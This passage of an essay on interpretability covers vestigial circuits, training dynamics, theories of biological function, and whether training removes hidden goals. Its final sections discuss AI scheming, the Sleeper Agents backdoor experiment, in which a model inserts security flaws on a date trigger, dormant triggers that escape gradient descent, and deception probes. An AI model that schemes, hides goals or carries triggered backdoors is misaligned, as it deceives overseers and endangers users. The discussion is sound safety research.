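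| 50,000 | 8.5% | 13.9% | 54.9% | 41 |
| 143,000 | 3.9% | 14.2% | 67.1% | 31 |

Ablating head 15.2 at the end of training removes at least 14% of the model's preference for the right verb, so the head is a weaker but still working channel rather than a vestigial one.

Head 15.7 is a better candidate because its score falls almost to zero. But the head is in layer 15, the model's last, so no later layer could leave its output unused or make up for its removal. The low score therefore probably means that the head has mostly stopped passing on the subject's number. If so, training has dismantled this part of the circuit.

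The neurons that fed the early heads mostly came to feed a different head. All 21 subject neurons in the set at step 18,000 were already in the larger set at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set. As head 13.7 replaced head 15.7, the neurons began to influence the verb through head 13.7 instead.

By the end of training, 18 neurons and head 13.7 carried most of the subject-verb agreement signal. Ten of the neurons respond to plural subjects, the head moves the subject's number to the position before the verb, and the other eight neurons affect the choice of verb. This circuit has a necessity of 78% and a sufficiency of 83%. Using all the neurons in the same layers and positions raises these scores only to 83% and 88%, with about 6,000 times as many neurons.

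Five of the last eight neurons push against the correct verb, and ablating all five strengthens the model's preference for it by about a quarter. These neurons may be harmful leftovers, but they could also lower the loss by making the model more cautious, since the loss penalizes overconfidence. The agreement score can't distinguish between these explanations, and it also doesn't measure any other work the heads may do.

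Ablating one part of the circuit can also understate the circuit's importance. When the researchers replaced the output of the whole layer-5 neuron block at the subject's position with its average, the loss on the correct verb changed by only 0.01 nats, even though that block contains one of the circuit's 18 neurons and the circuit as a whole clearly matters.

The smaller models also reorganized, and in six of the ten runs the leading head at the end differed from the one at step 2,000. In two of those six, the loss spiked late in training, and the models then relied on almost entirely different subject neurons. In one run, the subject neurons used at step 50,000 and those used at step 143,000 had none in common, and in the other run they had one. The neurons the models stopped using are worth checking for vestigial circuits, especially in the run whose spike came at about step 123,000, because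 training had only about 20,000 steps left to remove such circuits, though the spike itself could have disrupted them.

### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning means using examples in the input to do a task, without any change to the weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that small transformers can develop this ability during training and later lose it. Each input contained eight labeled images of handwritten characters, then a ninth image for the network to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could copy the label from a match. But each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize the labels instead.

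To test for in-context learning, the researchers randomly assigned the labels 0 and 1 to the characters, which made the memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above the 50% expected from guessing and then declined, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study had stopped at 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked, but most of these runs lasted 50 million. Training on more characters slowed the decline, but making the network deeper didn't prevent it.

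In-context learning declined even in runs without any regularization, so weight decay didn't cause the decline. A moderate L2 penalty seemed to prevent it, and the memorized labels faded instead. This suggests that in-context learning solves the task with smaller weights. Weight decay helped when applied to the MLP layers or the image encoder, but not when applied only to the attention layers. Singh and colleagues take this as evidence that in-context learning competes with memorization, which earlier work locates in the MLP layers.

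In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later examined the competition in a network with only two layers of attention heads. They found that a strategy we can call lookup replaces in-context learning. The network remembers which label goes with an image, but it can give that label only if the label also appears somewhere in the input.

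For example, suppose character X always had the label 24 in training and character Y always had the label 25. If the input swaps the labels, in-context learning gives 25 for X, and lookup gives 24. During training, the network switched from in-context answers to lookup answers on such inputs.

In-context learning and lookup use the same layer-2 heads, which find a label in the input and copy it to the output. In-context learning combines these with layer-1 heads that pass information about each image to the label after it, forming the same kind of circuit that continues repeated sequences. During lookup, the layer-1 heads attend from each position to itself instead.

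The researchers confirmed that the switch between strategies happened in layer 1 by combining layers from different checkpoints. Networks with layer 1 from an early checkpoint and the final layer 2 behaved almost as the original network had at that early checkpoint, provided that layer 2 had already formed by then. When the researchers kept layer 1 fixed and took layer 2 from later and later checkpoints, the behaviour stopped changing.

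### Why training builds a strategy that does not last

In-context learning formed partly because lookup was developing too. A network trained only on data that required in-context learning made little progress for a long time, but it learned quickly when given layer 2 from the end of an ordinary run.

This also worked with layer 2 from a network trained on data where only lookup could solve the task, but only if the layer was taken after roughly 10 to 32 million training sequences. Earlier versions weren't developed enough, and later ones had probably become too specialized. In-context learning also failed to appear if lookup had already formed completely.

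Singh and colleagues conclude that a passing strategy forms if it lowers the loss, shares parts with the strategy that will replace it, and is faster to learn. They describe this with a simple model, which becomes easier to follow if each of its vectors is a single number. In-context learning then has strength abc and lookup has strength dbc, where b and c are the shared parts. The loss is

L = [(1 − abc)² + 0.1](1 − dbc)² + 0.1a²d².

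The 0.1 inside the brackets represents errors that in-context learning can't remove. The last term represents the competition for layer 1.

The slope for a includes b and c as factors, so a hardly grows while b and c are small. Learning either strategy increases them. Once both have reached 1, the loss depends only on a and d:

| What the network has learned | a | d | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |
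| In-context learning | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Lookup | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |

If a is faster to learn than d, in-context learning comes first and brings the loss down to 0.1. The slope for d is then −0.2, compared with −2.2 when a and d were both zero. Lookup therefore still grows, but much more slowly. As d rises, the competition makes a large a add more to the loss, so the best value of a falls from 0.91 when d is 0.5 to 0.11 when d is 0.9. Gradient descent then removes in-context learning because keeping it would raise the loss.

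If the explanation is right, in-context learning should last when it can solve the task as well as lookup does. The researchers tested this by making the matching image in the input identical to the one the network had to label, which made the match easier to find, and in-context learning persisted.

Neither in-context learning nor the layer-2 heads were vestigial in the original experiment. In-context learning stopped being useful, but it didn't persist. The layer-2 heads persisted, but lookup still needed them.

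The finished network uses two layers for lookup, although a network with one layer can learn it. The two-layer arrangement isn't vestigial, because the network depends on it. Blocking layer 1's contribution to the content that layer 2 copies cut accuracy on a lookup test from 98.7% to 59.3%, where guessing gives 50%. The arrangement also may not come from in-context learning, because networks trained only on lookup developed a second layer that could support both strategies.

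These networks are far smaller than language models and learned artificial tasks, but language models also use simple strategies early in training. Trott describes work by Chang and colleagues (2024), who compared small language models' predictions with predictions based on how often words and word sequences occur. At around step 1,000, the models' predictions were most like those based on the frequencies of single words. They then most resembled predictions based on pairs of words, and later those based on longer sequences.

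### Features followed across checkpoints

A crosscoder lets researchers follow many features through training without choosing a behaviour first. It is a sparse autoencoder trained on activations from several checkpoints at once. It reconstructs the activations at checkpoint t as

Σ_i f_i w_i(t) + a constant,

where f_i is the activation of feature i on the current input, shared by all checkpoints, and w_i(t) is the feature's direction at checkpoint t. If a feature is missing at some checkpoint, the crosscoder's training shrinks its direction there almost to zero. The length of w_i(t) therefore measures whether the feature is present, but not whether the model uses it.

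In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) studied features in 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion weights. Most of the features belonged to two groups. Those in the first group were present in the random starting weights, weakened suddenly and recovered around step 128, then gradually decayed. Those in the second began to form around step 1,000.

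Most of the features that formed during training in the smaller model were present at more than 60% of the checkpoints. Because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come before step 1,000, a feature that formed at that step and never disappeared would be present at only 21 of them, or 66%. Most of these features must therefore have lasted until nearly the end of training. Their directions changed gradually, so a researcher who searched only for a feature's original direction could wrongly conclude that it had disappeared.

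The features that drive a behaviour can change even if most features last. Ge and colleagues found that, in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", three different features were the largest contributor to subject-verb agreement at different points in training. Two of them detect the end of a phrase such as "near the desk", and the one that became important later is more accurate.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured such changes directly. For each feature, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change a model's preference for the correct verb at each checkpoint. They then divided the size of this effect by its total over three checkpoints. Here are four features from Pythia-1b, with the share of their effect after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training:

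| What the feature detects | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word ending "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "man", alone or inside a word | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| Compound nouns, especially in scientific writing | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Among the 100 features with the largest effects on agreement, many of the most important mattered at both 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Others had nearly all their effect at just one checkpoint. Features for particular words or word endings generally became less important, and features for grammatical categories became more important.

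The compound-noun feature could be vestigial, because it affected agreement at 4 billion tokens but not at 286 billion. But the shares don't distinguish good effects from bad ones, so they can't show whether the feature helped. They also don't show whether it is still present, though the length of its direction at the last checkpoint would help to determine that.

The effect of the "man" feature had almost vanished by 4 billion tokens but was large again at 286 billion, so a structure that seems useless at one checkpoint may become useful later.

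How strongly a feature is present in a model and how much the model uses it can change by different amounts. Bayazit and colleagues compared changes in the length of each feature's direction with changes in the effect of ablating it. On one agreement task in Pythia-1b, the rank correlation between the two changes was 0.69 from 4 billion to 286 billion training tokens, but only 0.32 from 128 million to 1 billion. Each figure covers only ten features, so neither is precise, but they suggest that some features may remain strong after losing their influence, as we would expect of vestigial features.

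The crosscoder also misses part of what the model computes. Replacing the activations at the last checkpoint with the crosscoder's reconstruction raised the loss by 0.54 nats, and the missing part could include a vestigial feature.

### What fine-tuning leaves behind

Fine-tuning can suddenly make a structure useless because it changes the loss. A feature that helped a model predict web pages may no longer help once the model is being trained to answer questions politely. Fine-tuning is also usually too short for weight decay to remove much.

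In an early example, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 to favour the less toxic of two continuations (*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*). The model became less toxic but still had the directions that promote toxic words. Training had made small changes that mostly kept the model from activating these directions, and the researchers could restore the toxic behaviour.

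Fine-tuning bypassed these directions but left them intact. They probably helped the original model predict toxic text, and they would probably still help predict toxic web pages if the fine-tuned model activated them. They no longer help with the new training task, so whether they are useful now depends on which loss we use.

Fine-tuning on a narrow topic also adds structures. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations before and after such training, as the models processed the first five tokens of ordinary web texts. The average difference revealed the fine-tuning topic, even though the texts were unrelated to it. For example, when the researchers amplified the difference in a model trained on false facts about baking, it wrote about cakes in reply to an unrelated request.

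To measure how much these traces reveal, the researchers asked an AI agent to work out what 33 models had learned in fine-tuning. With information from the activation differences and up to five questions to each model, it identified the general topic for 91% of them. Without that information, it did so for only 39%, even with 50 questions.

The trace helped the models on their fine-tuning data, though it looks like a useless leftover on ordinary text. Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along the trace's direction with the corresponding part from the original model. This clearly raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models they tested. On ordinary text, it lowered the loss in two of them and raised it slightly in the third, by no more than a control direction did.

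Every fine-tuning text has the same topic, so the model can lower its loss by representing that topic all the time. The trace this leaves therefore still helps with the fine-tuning task. When the researchers added just one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts, the traces became much weaker, but in some cases the model also learned less of what they wanted to teach it.

### Which structures are vestigial

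None of these structures clearly meets all three conditions:

| Structure | Past benefit | No present benefit | Persists | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 15.7 in Pythia-1b | Yes, for agreement | Almost none for agreement | Probably not | Replaced |
| Head 15.2 in Pythia-1b | Yes, for agreement | Still helps | Yes | Kept as a weaker channel |
| In-context learning in small transformers | Yes | Met | No | Replaced |
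| Layer-2 heads in the same networks | Yes | Still help | Yes | Reused |
| Compound-noun feature in Pythia-1b | Possibly | Met for agreement | Unknown | Possibly vestigial |
| Toxicity directions in GPT-2 | Probably | Met only for the new loss | Yes | Bypassed |
| Traces of narrow fine-tuning | Yes | Still help on the fine-tuning data | Yes | Still in use |

Vestigial circuits could be common without being noticed, because researchers usually look for the components that matter most at each checkpoint and stop following them once they lose their influence. Finding a vestigial circuit requires choosing a component that mattered early in training and continuing to measure both its activity and its effect on the loss.

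Researchers could also try to create a vestigial structure by fine-tuning a model on a narrow topic, confirming that the trace this leaves lowers the loss, and then continuing training on ordinary text. Gradient descent should weaken the trace wherever it raises the new loss. If the new training data contains nothing on the old topic, and part of the trace remains after ablating it no longer changes the new loss, that part would be vestigial with respect to that loss.

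## What a structure's existence says about its purpose

People who find a regular structure in a trained network often assume that it must be there for a reason. The reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The network contains the structure.
2. Training produced it.
3. Training keeps only what lowers the loss.
4. Therefore, the structure is there because it lowers the loss.

### Testing the premises

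Deciding whether a network contains a structure takes interpretation as well as observation. Biderman and colleagues describe work by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) on BERT, in which single neurons and directions seemed to stand for simple concepts, partly because of the geometry of the activations and partly because the researchers had looked at narrow datasets. Testing a supposed feature on a different kind of text is an easy way to catch this.

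Training may not have produced the structure either, since Heap and colleagues found features with plausible descriptions in networks with random weights.

The weakest premise is that training keeps only what lowers the loss. Gradient descent does not remove harmless structures, and hitchhiking can strengthen structures that contribute nothing.

Even if we granted all three premises, the conclusion wouldn't tell us when the structure lowered the loss or which of its effects lowered it. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope discuss the second question in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, using an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A frog snaps at flies. Where the frog lives, small black dots in the air are usually flies, so snapping at dots and snapping at flies get it the same food. Natural selection can't favour one over the other, and there may be no fact about whether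 the frog's reflex is for catching flies or for catching dots.

Trott found a similar problem with the attention heads that link "lamb" to "marinated". In smaller models, these heads worked poorly when the wording changed, which suggests that they do something simpler, such as attending to the previous word. If the helpful word nearly always comes just before the noun in the training text, "links the noun to the helpful word" and "attends to the previous word" explain the heads' contribution to the loss equally well.

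*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (Arthur, 2026) uses the example of a lock with 23 wheels of 26 letters each. Guessing whole combinations at one per second would take about 10²⁵ years, but if each correct letter stays in place once found, the search takes about ten minutes. A structure with many coordinated parts is therefore strong evidence of a process that built on partial successes, but not strong evidence that the structure itself was one of those successes. Othello networks, for example, represent squares that they don't need for predicting the next move.

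Reasoning from a structure to its purpose can also be a very good source of predictions. Biderman and colleagues describe how Charles Darwin examined an orchid from Madagascar in 1862. Its nectar spur was nearly 30 cm long, and he predicted that the island had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar. Biologists found the moth more than four decades later. The equivalent for a network is to predict that removing the structure raises the loss on some inputs, and then to look for those inputs.

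### Two meanings of function

Philosophers of biology have spent fifty years separating the different meanings of "purpose". Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a part's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. *Functions and Populations* (Garson 2024) gives the example of zebra stripes, which deter biting flies. Stripes kept flies away in the past, so striped zebras left more offspring, which is part of the reason zebras have stripes today. On this view, a part's function, which we can call its selected function, is what natural selection or a similar process recently selected it for.

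A selected function depends on history, so a part can have a function it is unable to perform. For example, a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Ruth Garrett Millikan, who calls these proper functions, and Karen Neander both developed theories of this kind, which can account for malfunction.

In *Functional Analysis* (1975), Cummins attacked the assumption that a part's function has to explain why the part is present. He defined a function as a contribution to something the whole system can do. In a simplified version of the formal definition quoted in *Dispositionalism and Dysfunction*, part x has the function of doing φ in system S if x can do φ and this helps to explain how S can do ψ. For example, the heart's function is to pump blood if we want to explain circulation. We can call this kind of function a causal role, and it is always relative to some capacity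 ψ.

Ablation experiments measure the causal role a component plays in a particular capacity. When Yao and colleagues removed an attention head and the model's preference for the right verb fell, the capacity was subject-verb agreement. The loss is also relative to a capacity, which is predicting the training text.

The two kinds of function can differ. For example, GPT-2's directions for toxic words probably helped it predict web pages before fine-tuning bypassed them. A developer could now add a separate program that reads activity along these directions to flag toxic prompts.

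| Stage | Selected function | Causal role |
|---|---|---|
| After the original training | Predicting toxic text | Predicting toxic text |
| After fine-tuning | Predicting toxic text | Almost none in the model's usual output |
| After adding the program | Predicting toxic text | Helping the program to flag prompts |

The middle column stays the same only if the original training still counts as recent. Garson's summary of the theory includes the word "recently" but doesn't specify how many steps of fine-tuning would make the old function lapse.

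### Spandrels, exaptations and junk DNA

Biologists have argued for decades over whether a trait's existence shows that it serves a purpose. In 1979, Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin compared some traits to the spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the tapering spaces left where a dome rests on rounded arches. Any dome built on arches creates spandrels, but the mosaics in St Mark's fit them so well that a visitor might think the architect designed the spaces to hold the mosaics. Gould and Lewontin complained that biologists invented an advantage for every trait and rarely considered that it might be a consequence of how the body is built.

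Transformers share weights across positions, so they also compute features at positions where those features have no use. The false readings caused by superposition are another by-product that serves no purpose.

In 1982 Gould and Elisabeth Vrba added a second term, exaptation, for a trait that is useful now but that selection didn't build for its current use. Their best-known example is feathers, which probably kept animals warm before they helped any to fly. Millikan treats exaptations and useful spandrels as two kinds of causal role. The nearly unused neurons in networks that had learned modular addition are a possible example of exaptation, because they later helped those networks learn subtraction.

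An exaptation can also acquire a selected function if selection begins to maintain it for its new use. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) applies this idea to whole models, comparing them to a wallpaper cleaner whose manufacturer stopped refining it for cleaning once it had another use. Similarly, a language model's function is at first to predict the next token, and further training gives it other functions.

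The dispute was sharpest over the human genome. In 2012 the ENCODE consortium reported biochemical functions for 80% of it, counting DNA that cells copied into RNA or that proteins attached to, among other signs of activity. Critics, including Ford Doolittle and Dan Graur, objected that DNA can be active without having a function. Comparisons between species suggest that selection preserves only around a tenth of our DNA. Doolittle also noted that some animals, including some lungfish, have genomes many times larger than ours but no obvious need for many times more functional DNA.

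Garson cites Doolittle's critique as an example of the confusion that follows when biologists switch between two senses of "function". The 80% and 10% figures measure different things. Biochemical activity doesn't even show that a stretch of DNA has a causal role, because a protein can bind to it without affecting anything the cell does.

A feature activating on some inputs does not establish that it has a function, just as a protein attaching to DNA does not establish that the DNA has one. In 2013, Sean Eddy proposed a control for ENCODE that would put random DNA into human cells and measure how much of it looked functional by the same criteria. He expected a good deal of it to pass. Heap and colleagues applied the same control to neural networks by using random transformers, and many of the features from those transformers passed.

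### How far training resembles natural selection

Selected functions require a process of selection, and philosophers disagree about whether training is one. The question matters because, on one influential theory, an internal state represents something only if it has the right selected function. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) defends the view that training is a form of artificial selection, in which a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in minimising the loss. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) grants that models undergo something like learning, but finds it less clear that they undergo the relevant kind of selection. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that the problem limits what a model's features can be about, and concludes that before fine-tuning they represent statistics of which words occur together.

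Both processes make small changes that build on earlier ones, without a plan for the final result. Both can leave by-products and remnants.

One difference is where the changes come from. Natural selection works on random variations among many individuals, while gradient descent calculates which way to move each weight of a single network. This affects how a new structure gets started. Arthur gives the standard equation for a trait that a share p of a population has, which can be written as

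dp/dt = σp(1 − p),

where σ is the trait's advantage. If nobody has the trait, p is 0 and it can't spread, however useful it would be. Gradient descent can start from nothing. In the two-weight network, b began at zero and grew immediately. But if a structure's effect is the product of two weights and both are zero, neither has a slope, and the structure needs a chance start much as a trait needs a mutation.

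Having only one network needn't rule out selection. Garson argues that parts of a single organism can acquire functions if some outlast others because of what they do. Neurons, for example, don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of their shape or connections. Garson adds that the parts must belong to a population, meaning they affect one another's chances of persisting. Otherwise rocks on a beach would have functions too, since hard ones outlast soft ones.

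Some circuits meet this standard. In small transformers, in-context learning and lookup competed for the same layer, and lookup won because it lowered the loss further, so lookup would have a selected function. A pattern left over from the random starting weights is more like a hard rock, in that it persists only because nothing wears it away.

Evolution and training also differ in how they remove structures. Cave fish lose their eyes over many generations, partly because mutations accumulate in genes that selection no longer protects. An idle neuron in an ordinary network takes no extra compute to run, and training has no steady supply of mutations to degrade it. A neuron's existence is therefore weaker evidence that it is useful than an eye's existence is. Junk DNA is a better comparison, because it takes few resources to maintain and disappears slowly.

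### The case for studying how structures arise

Naomi Saphra's 2023 essay in The Gradient, *Interpretability Creationism*, argues that researchers who look only at finished models repeat a mistake biologists made before Darwin. For centuries, Europeans saw a bird feeding a cuckoo chick as a generous host. Once biologists considered how the cuckoo's habits had evolved, the bird looked more like a dupe. Saphra argues that without a model's training history, it is hard to tell a pleasing story from a useful analysis.

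Saphra lists several ways a structure's history changes how we interpret it. The structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone. It may have needed another structure to exist first, as a complex eye needs cells that sense light. It may be weak because it lost a competition with another structure, as sight can be in animals that rely on smell. Or it may be a side effect, which Saphra compares to junk DNA.

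Saphra's own research shows how an explanation of finished models can go wrong. Her coauthors had trained text classifiers many times from different random seeds and found that the results fell into clusters, which handled unfamiliar examples differently. The team suspected that each run had become trapped in one region of weight space, but one cluster could instead have contained slower runs that would later join the other. They settled the question by looking at several checkpoints. Models near the centre of either cluster became more firmly attached to it during training, although some other models did move to the better cluster.

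Saphra argues in the essay that intervening on a structure in the finished model can be misleading, because it puts the network in a state that never occurred in training, where the network may behave erratically whether or not the structure matters. She gave Quanta Magazine the example of a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may merely interact strongly with the parts that handle French. If a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should appear together in training, and their strengths should vary together across runs with different random starts.

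Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, propose that the whole field study how training produces models. An explanation of training applies to every model that the process could produce, while an explanation of one finished model applies only to that model's weights. They cite Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found that the general mechanism behind a behaviour stays fairly constant across checkpoints and model sizes, although the neurons involved change a good deal. A statement such as "neuron 347 in layer 8 detects indirect objects" therefore describes a detail that happened to arise in one model.

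One proposal is to judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, intervene when training is going wrong, and eventually design training that reliably produces the property. Researchers can already predict a large model's loss from smaller models, but they can't do this for most other properties.

Their main example of the harm in ignoring training history is the class-selective neuron. They say these neurons were found to damage performance, and that Ranadive and colleagues (2023) then explained why by showing that the neurons are a vestige of early training. The first claim is too strong, since Leavitt and Morcos saw a benefit from reducing selectivity in only one of three networks.

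### What the finished network can show on its own

A researcher who wants to know how a network works can reply that its history doesn't matter. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature formed by chance that is physically identical to an ordinary person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) uses the case to ask whether something with the right organisation but no history can represent anything. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce the exact weights of Pythia-1b. No part of the resulting network would have a function it was selected for. Yet every ablation would give the same result as in the real model, and head 13.7 would still carry the subject's number to the verb.

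This is Cummins's position applied to networks, and it seems right as far as causal roles go. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* agrees with Cummins that the main aim of functional analysis is to explain what a system can do now, but objects that he went too far in treating a part's origin as irrelevant to its function in general.

In her essay, Saphra concedes that some claims need no training history, such as the claim that a neuron activates in the presence of some property. Even ancient people, she writes, could see that eyes see, hearts pump blood, "and brains are refrigerators". The last example is ironic, since many of them did think the brain cooled the blood. But evidence about the effects of brain injuries corrected that mistake, and nobody needed to know how brains evolved to correct it.

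Training history also has limits as evidence. Two things can appear at the same step of training without either causing the other, and Saphra agrees that causal claims need interventions. Trott combined history with interventions by ablating heads at every checkpoint, but treats the resulting causal history as only one of several connected kinds of evidence.

The faults that Saphra finds in interventions are also avoidable. Swapping activations between matching sentences, as Yao and colleagues did, disturbs the network much less than setting them to zero. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) presents the two kinds of work as complementary, with one describing mechanisms and the other explaining how they form. Interventions on the finished model are enough to predict the effect of deleting a head, but not to explain why the head is there or to predict whether the next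 training run will produce one like it.

### Would training remove a hidden goal?

Some researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI behaves well in training while secretly pursuing its own goal. Pope and Belrose argued in *AI is easy to control* (2023) that training works against this. They wrote that if an AI is secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent will detect the plan, because it can turn the circuitry behind the plan into "circuits that directly improve performance". Steven Byrnes quotes the passage in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*.

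Inferring a structure's purpose from its existence requires assuming that training keeps only what lowers the loss. The strength of this inference depends on what the structure does during training.

Suppose the machinery for a plan is dormant because the neuron that triggers it fires only when the text mentions an event that never appears in the training data. The neuron is off on all the training data, and small changes to its weights leave it off, so the gradient of the loss with respect to those weights is zero. Gradient descent therefore leaves them unchanged, even though the network might be able to use the neuron for something better. Weight decay would shrink the weights over a long training run but barely change them during fine-tuning.

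In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training afterwards often failed to remove this behaviour. The experiment shows that a developer can't count on later training to remove such behaviour, but not that ordinary training would produce it, since the researchers trained it in on purpose.

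Pope and Belrose have a stronger case if the AI is actively planning during training and the planning doesn't help. The neurons involved are then active, so their weights can have nonzero gradients, and training can put them to other uses. Byrnes objects that people can keep a secret desire for years while thinking millions of other thoughts, but he suspects this is because the brain learns desires by a cruder method than gradient descent. His objection therefore applies to AI trained more like a brain. For AI trained like current language models, he finds many of the optimistic claims plausible, and many of the pessimistic ones too.

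The case that worries people most is a schemer, which performs well in training because it has worked out that this serves its goal. The goal then helps produce the right answers, so it lowers the loss, and the premise gives no reason to expect its removal. Pope and Belrose would need the stronger premise that training replaces whatever lowers the loss with the most direct way of doing so. Something like this happened in grokking, where weight decay favoured the circuit that needed smaller weights. But a network can also keep a less efficient solution for a long time, and nobody knows whether pursuing a goal would take larger weights than handling each task directly.

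In *Counting arguments*, Belrose and Pope add a reason why training might never build such a goal. Some writers imagine an AI with a general planning engine and a separate slot that holds its goal. *Counting arguments* quotes Beren Millidge's argument that this design takes extra capacity, because the network has to keep information that is irrelevant to its present goal in case another goal requires it. Toy models of superposition support this to some extent, since they give no space to a feature with no importance. But real networks learn a lot that they don't need, including the colour of borders around photographs. A language model also has to predict text by people with every sort of goal, so much of the supposedly irrelevant information lowers its loss.

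The essay mainly disputes the counting argument, which Joe Carlsmith set out in a report on scheming. According to this argument, very many goals would lead a schemer to perform well in training, but only a few would make an AI do so without scheming, so training is more likely to produce a schemer. Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that networks never generalise. A network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems could give any answers to the other 99,999,008, and almost all the functions that fit the training problems get nearly everything else wrong, yet trained networks do generalise. Belrose and Pope put the chance of scheming arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

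Critics replied in the comments that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Evan Hubinger counts settings of the weights instead of functions. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count favours networks that generalise. Byrnes added that this makes the counting and simplicity arguments the same, and that a very simple specification of an AI's goal might leave the goal itself to chance. He accepts that deception takes more computation than honesty, which is evidence against scheming, but thinks this evidence could be extremely weak.

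The loss leaves much of a network's internal structure undetermined, as the counting argument correctly assumes. But the argument also requires an estimate of how likely training is to reach each possible structure. That likelihood is determined by the starting weights and the optimizer, so it can't be derived from the loss or a count of goals.

### Does a concept inside a model show that the model uses it?

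A researcher who finds a direction for deception in a language model's activations might conclude that the model is deceiving people. This inference depends on the premise that training removes everything unused, so that any concept found in a finished model must be in use. The argument that training would remove a hidden goal depends on the same premise. Anyone who relies on training to remove a dormant goal should therefore be alarmed by a deception feature, and can't dismiss it on the grounds that networks contain many unused things.

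A simpler reason not to be alarmed by a deception feature is that a model needs to represent deception to predict training text such as fraud trials, spy novels and advice on poker. Suppose all models that deceive have such a feature, and so do 99% of models that never deceive. If a researcher initially put the chance that a model was deceptive at 10%, finding the feature should raise that estimate to only 10.1%.

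The case for a stronger conclusion rests on how well deception probes work. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that probes trained on contrasting honest and deceptive instructions score 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from their training data. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen deceptive example above an honest one, so random guessing would score 0.5. This is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than particular wordings. That may be enough for a warning system, which only has to be right about when deception occurs.

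*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) built probes for 16 types of deception in the version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion weights. Only 8 of the 16 probes were among the three best at detecting the type they were built for. The researchers suspect that many of the probes partly detect a general intention to deceive, but they leave stronger causal evidence to future work.

The problem of Fodor's frog also arises in practice, when researchers fit probes. If they fit a probe for truth only on examples in which the model answers honestly, the true answer always matches the model's answer, so the probe could be tracking either. When the model lies, a probe that tracks the model's answer will score below 0.5 on truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* argues that such a score doesn't show that the model has stopped representing the truth. A probe that scores 0.1 would score 0.9 if we reversed its output,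 so the activations still carry information related to the truth.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which something is a representation only if its function is to encode information and thereby drive behaviour. Reading a direction with a probe doesn't show that it meets this standard, because someone still has to test what the direction does.

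We can also know a component's role without being able to infer what the whole system pursues. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that uses a language model to generate many possible plans for an operation and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. The classifier's score is an explicit objective inside the system. But with enough plans to choose from, the program would find plans that fool the classifier, such as telling staff to clean the operating room forever and never operate, rather than scheme to prevent lawsuits.

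To show that a model uses a deception feature, researchers would have to change the feature in cases where the model already deceives and see whether the deception stops. Strengthening the feature until the model starts lying is weaker evidence, because it shows only that the feature can cause lies, and the model's ordinary lies could have another cause. Removing the feature also has to leave the model able to do the task honestly. Otherwise the lies may have stopped only because the model no longer understands the situation.
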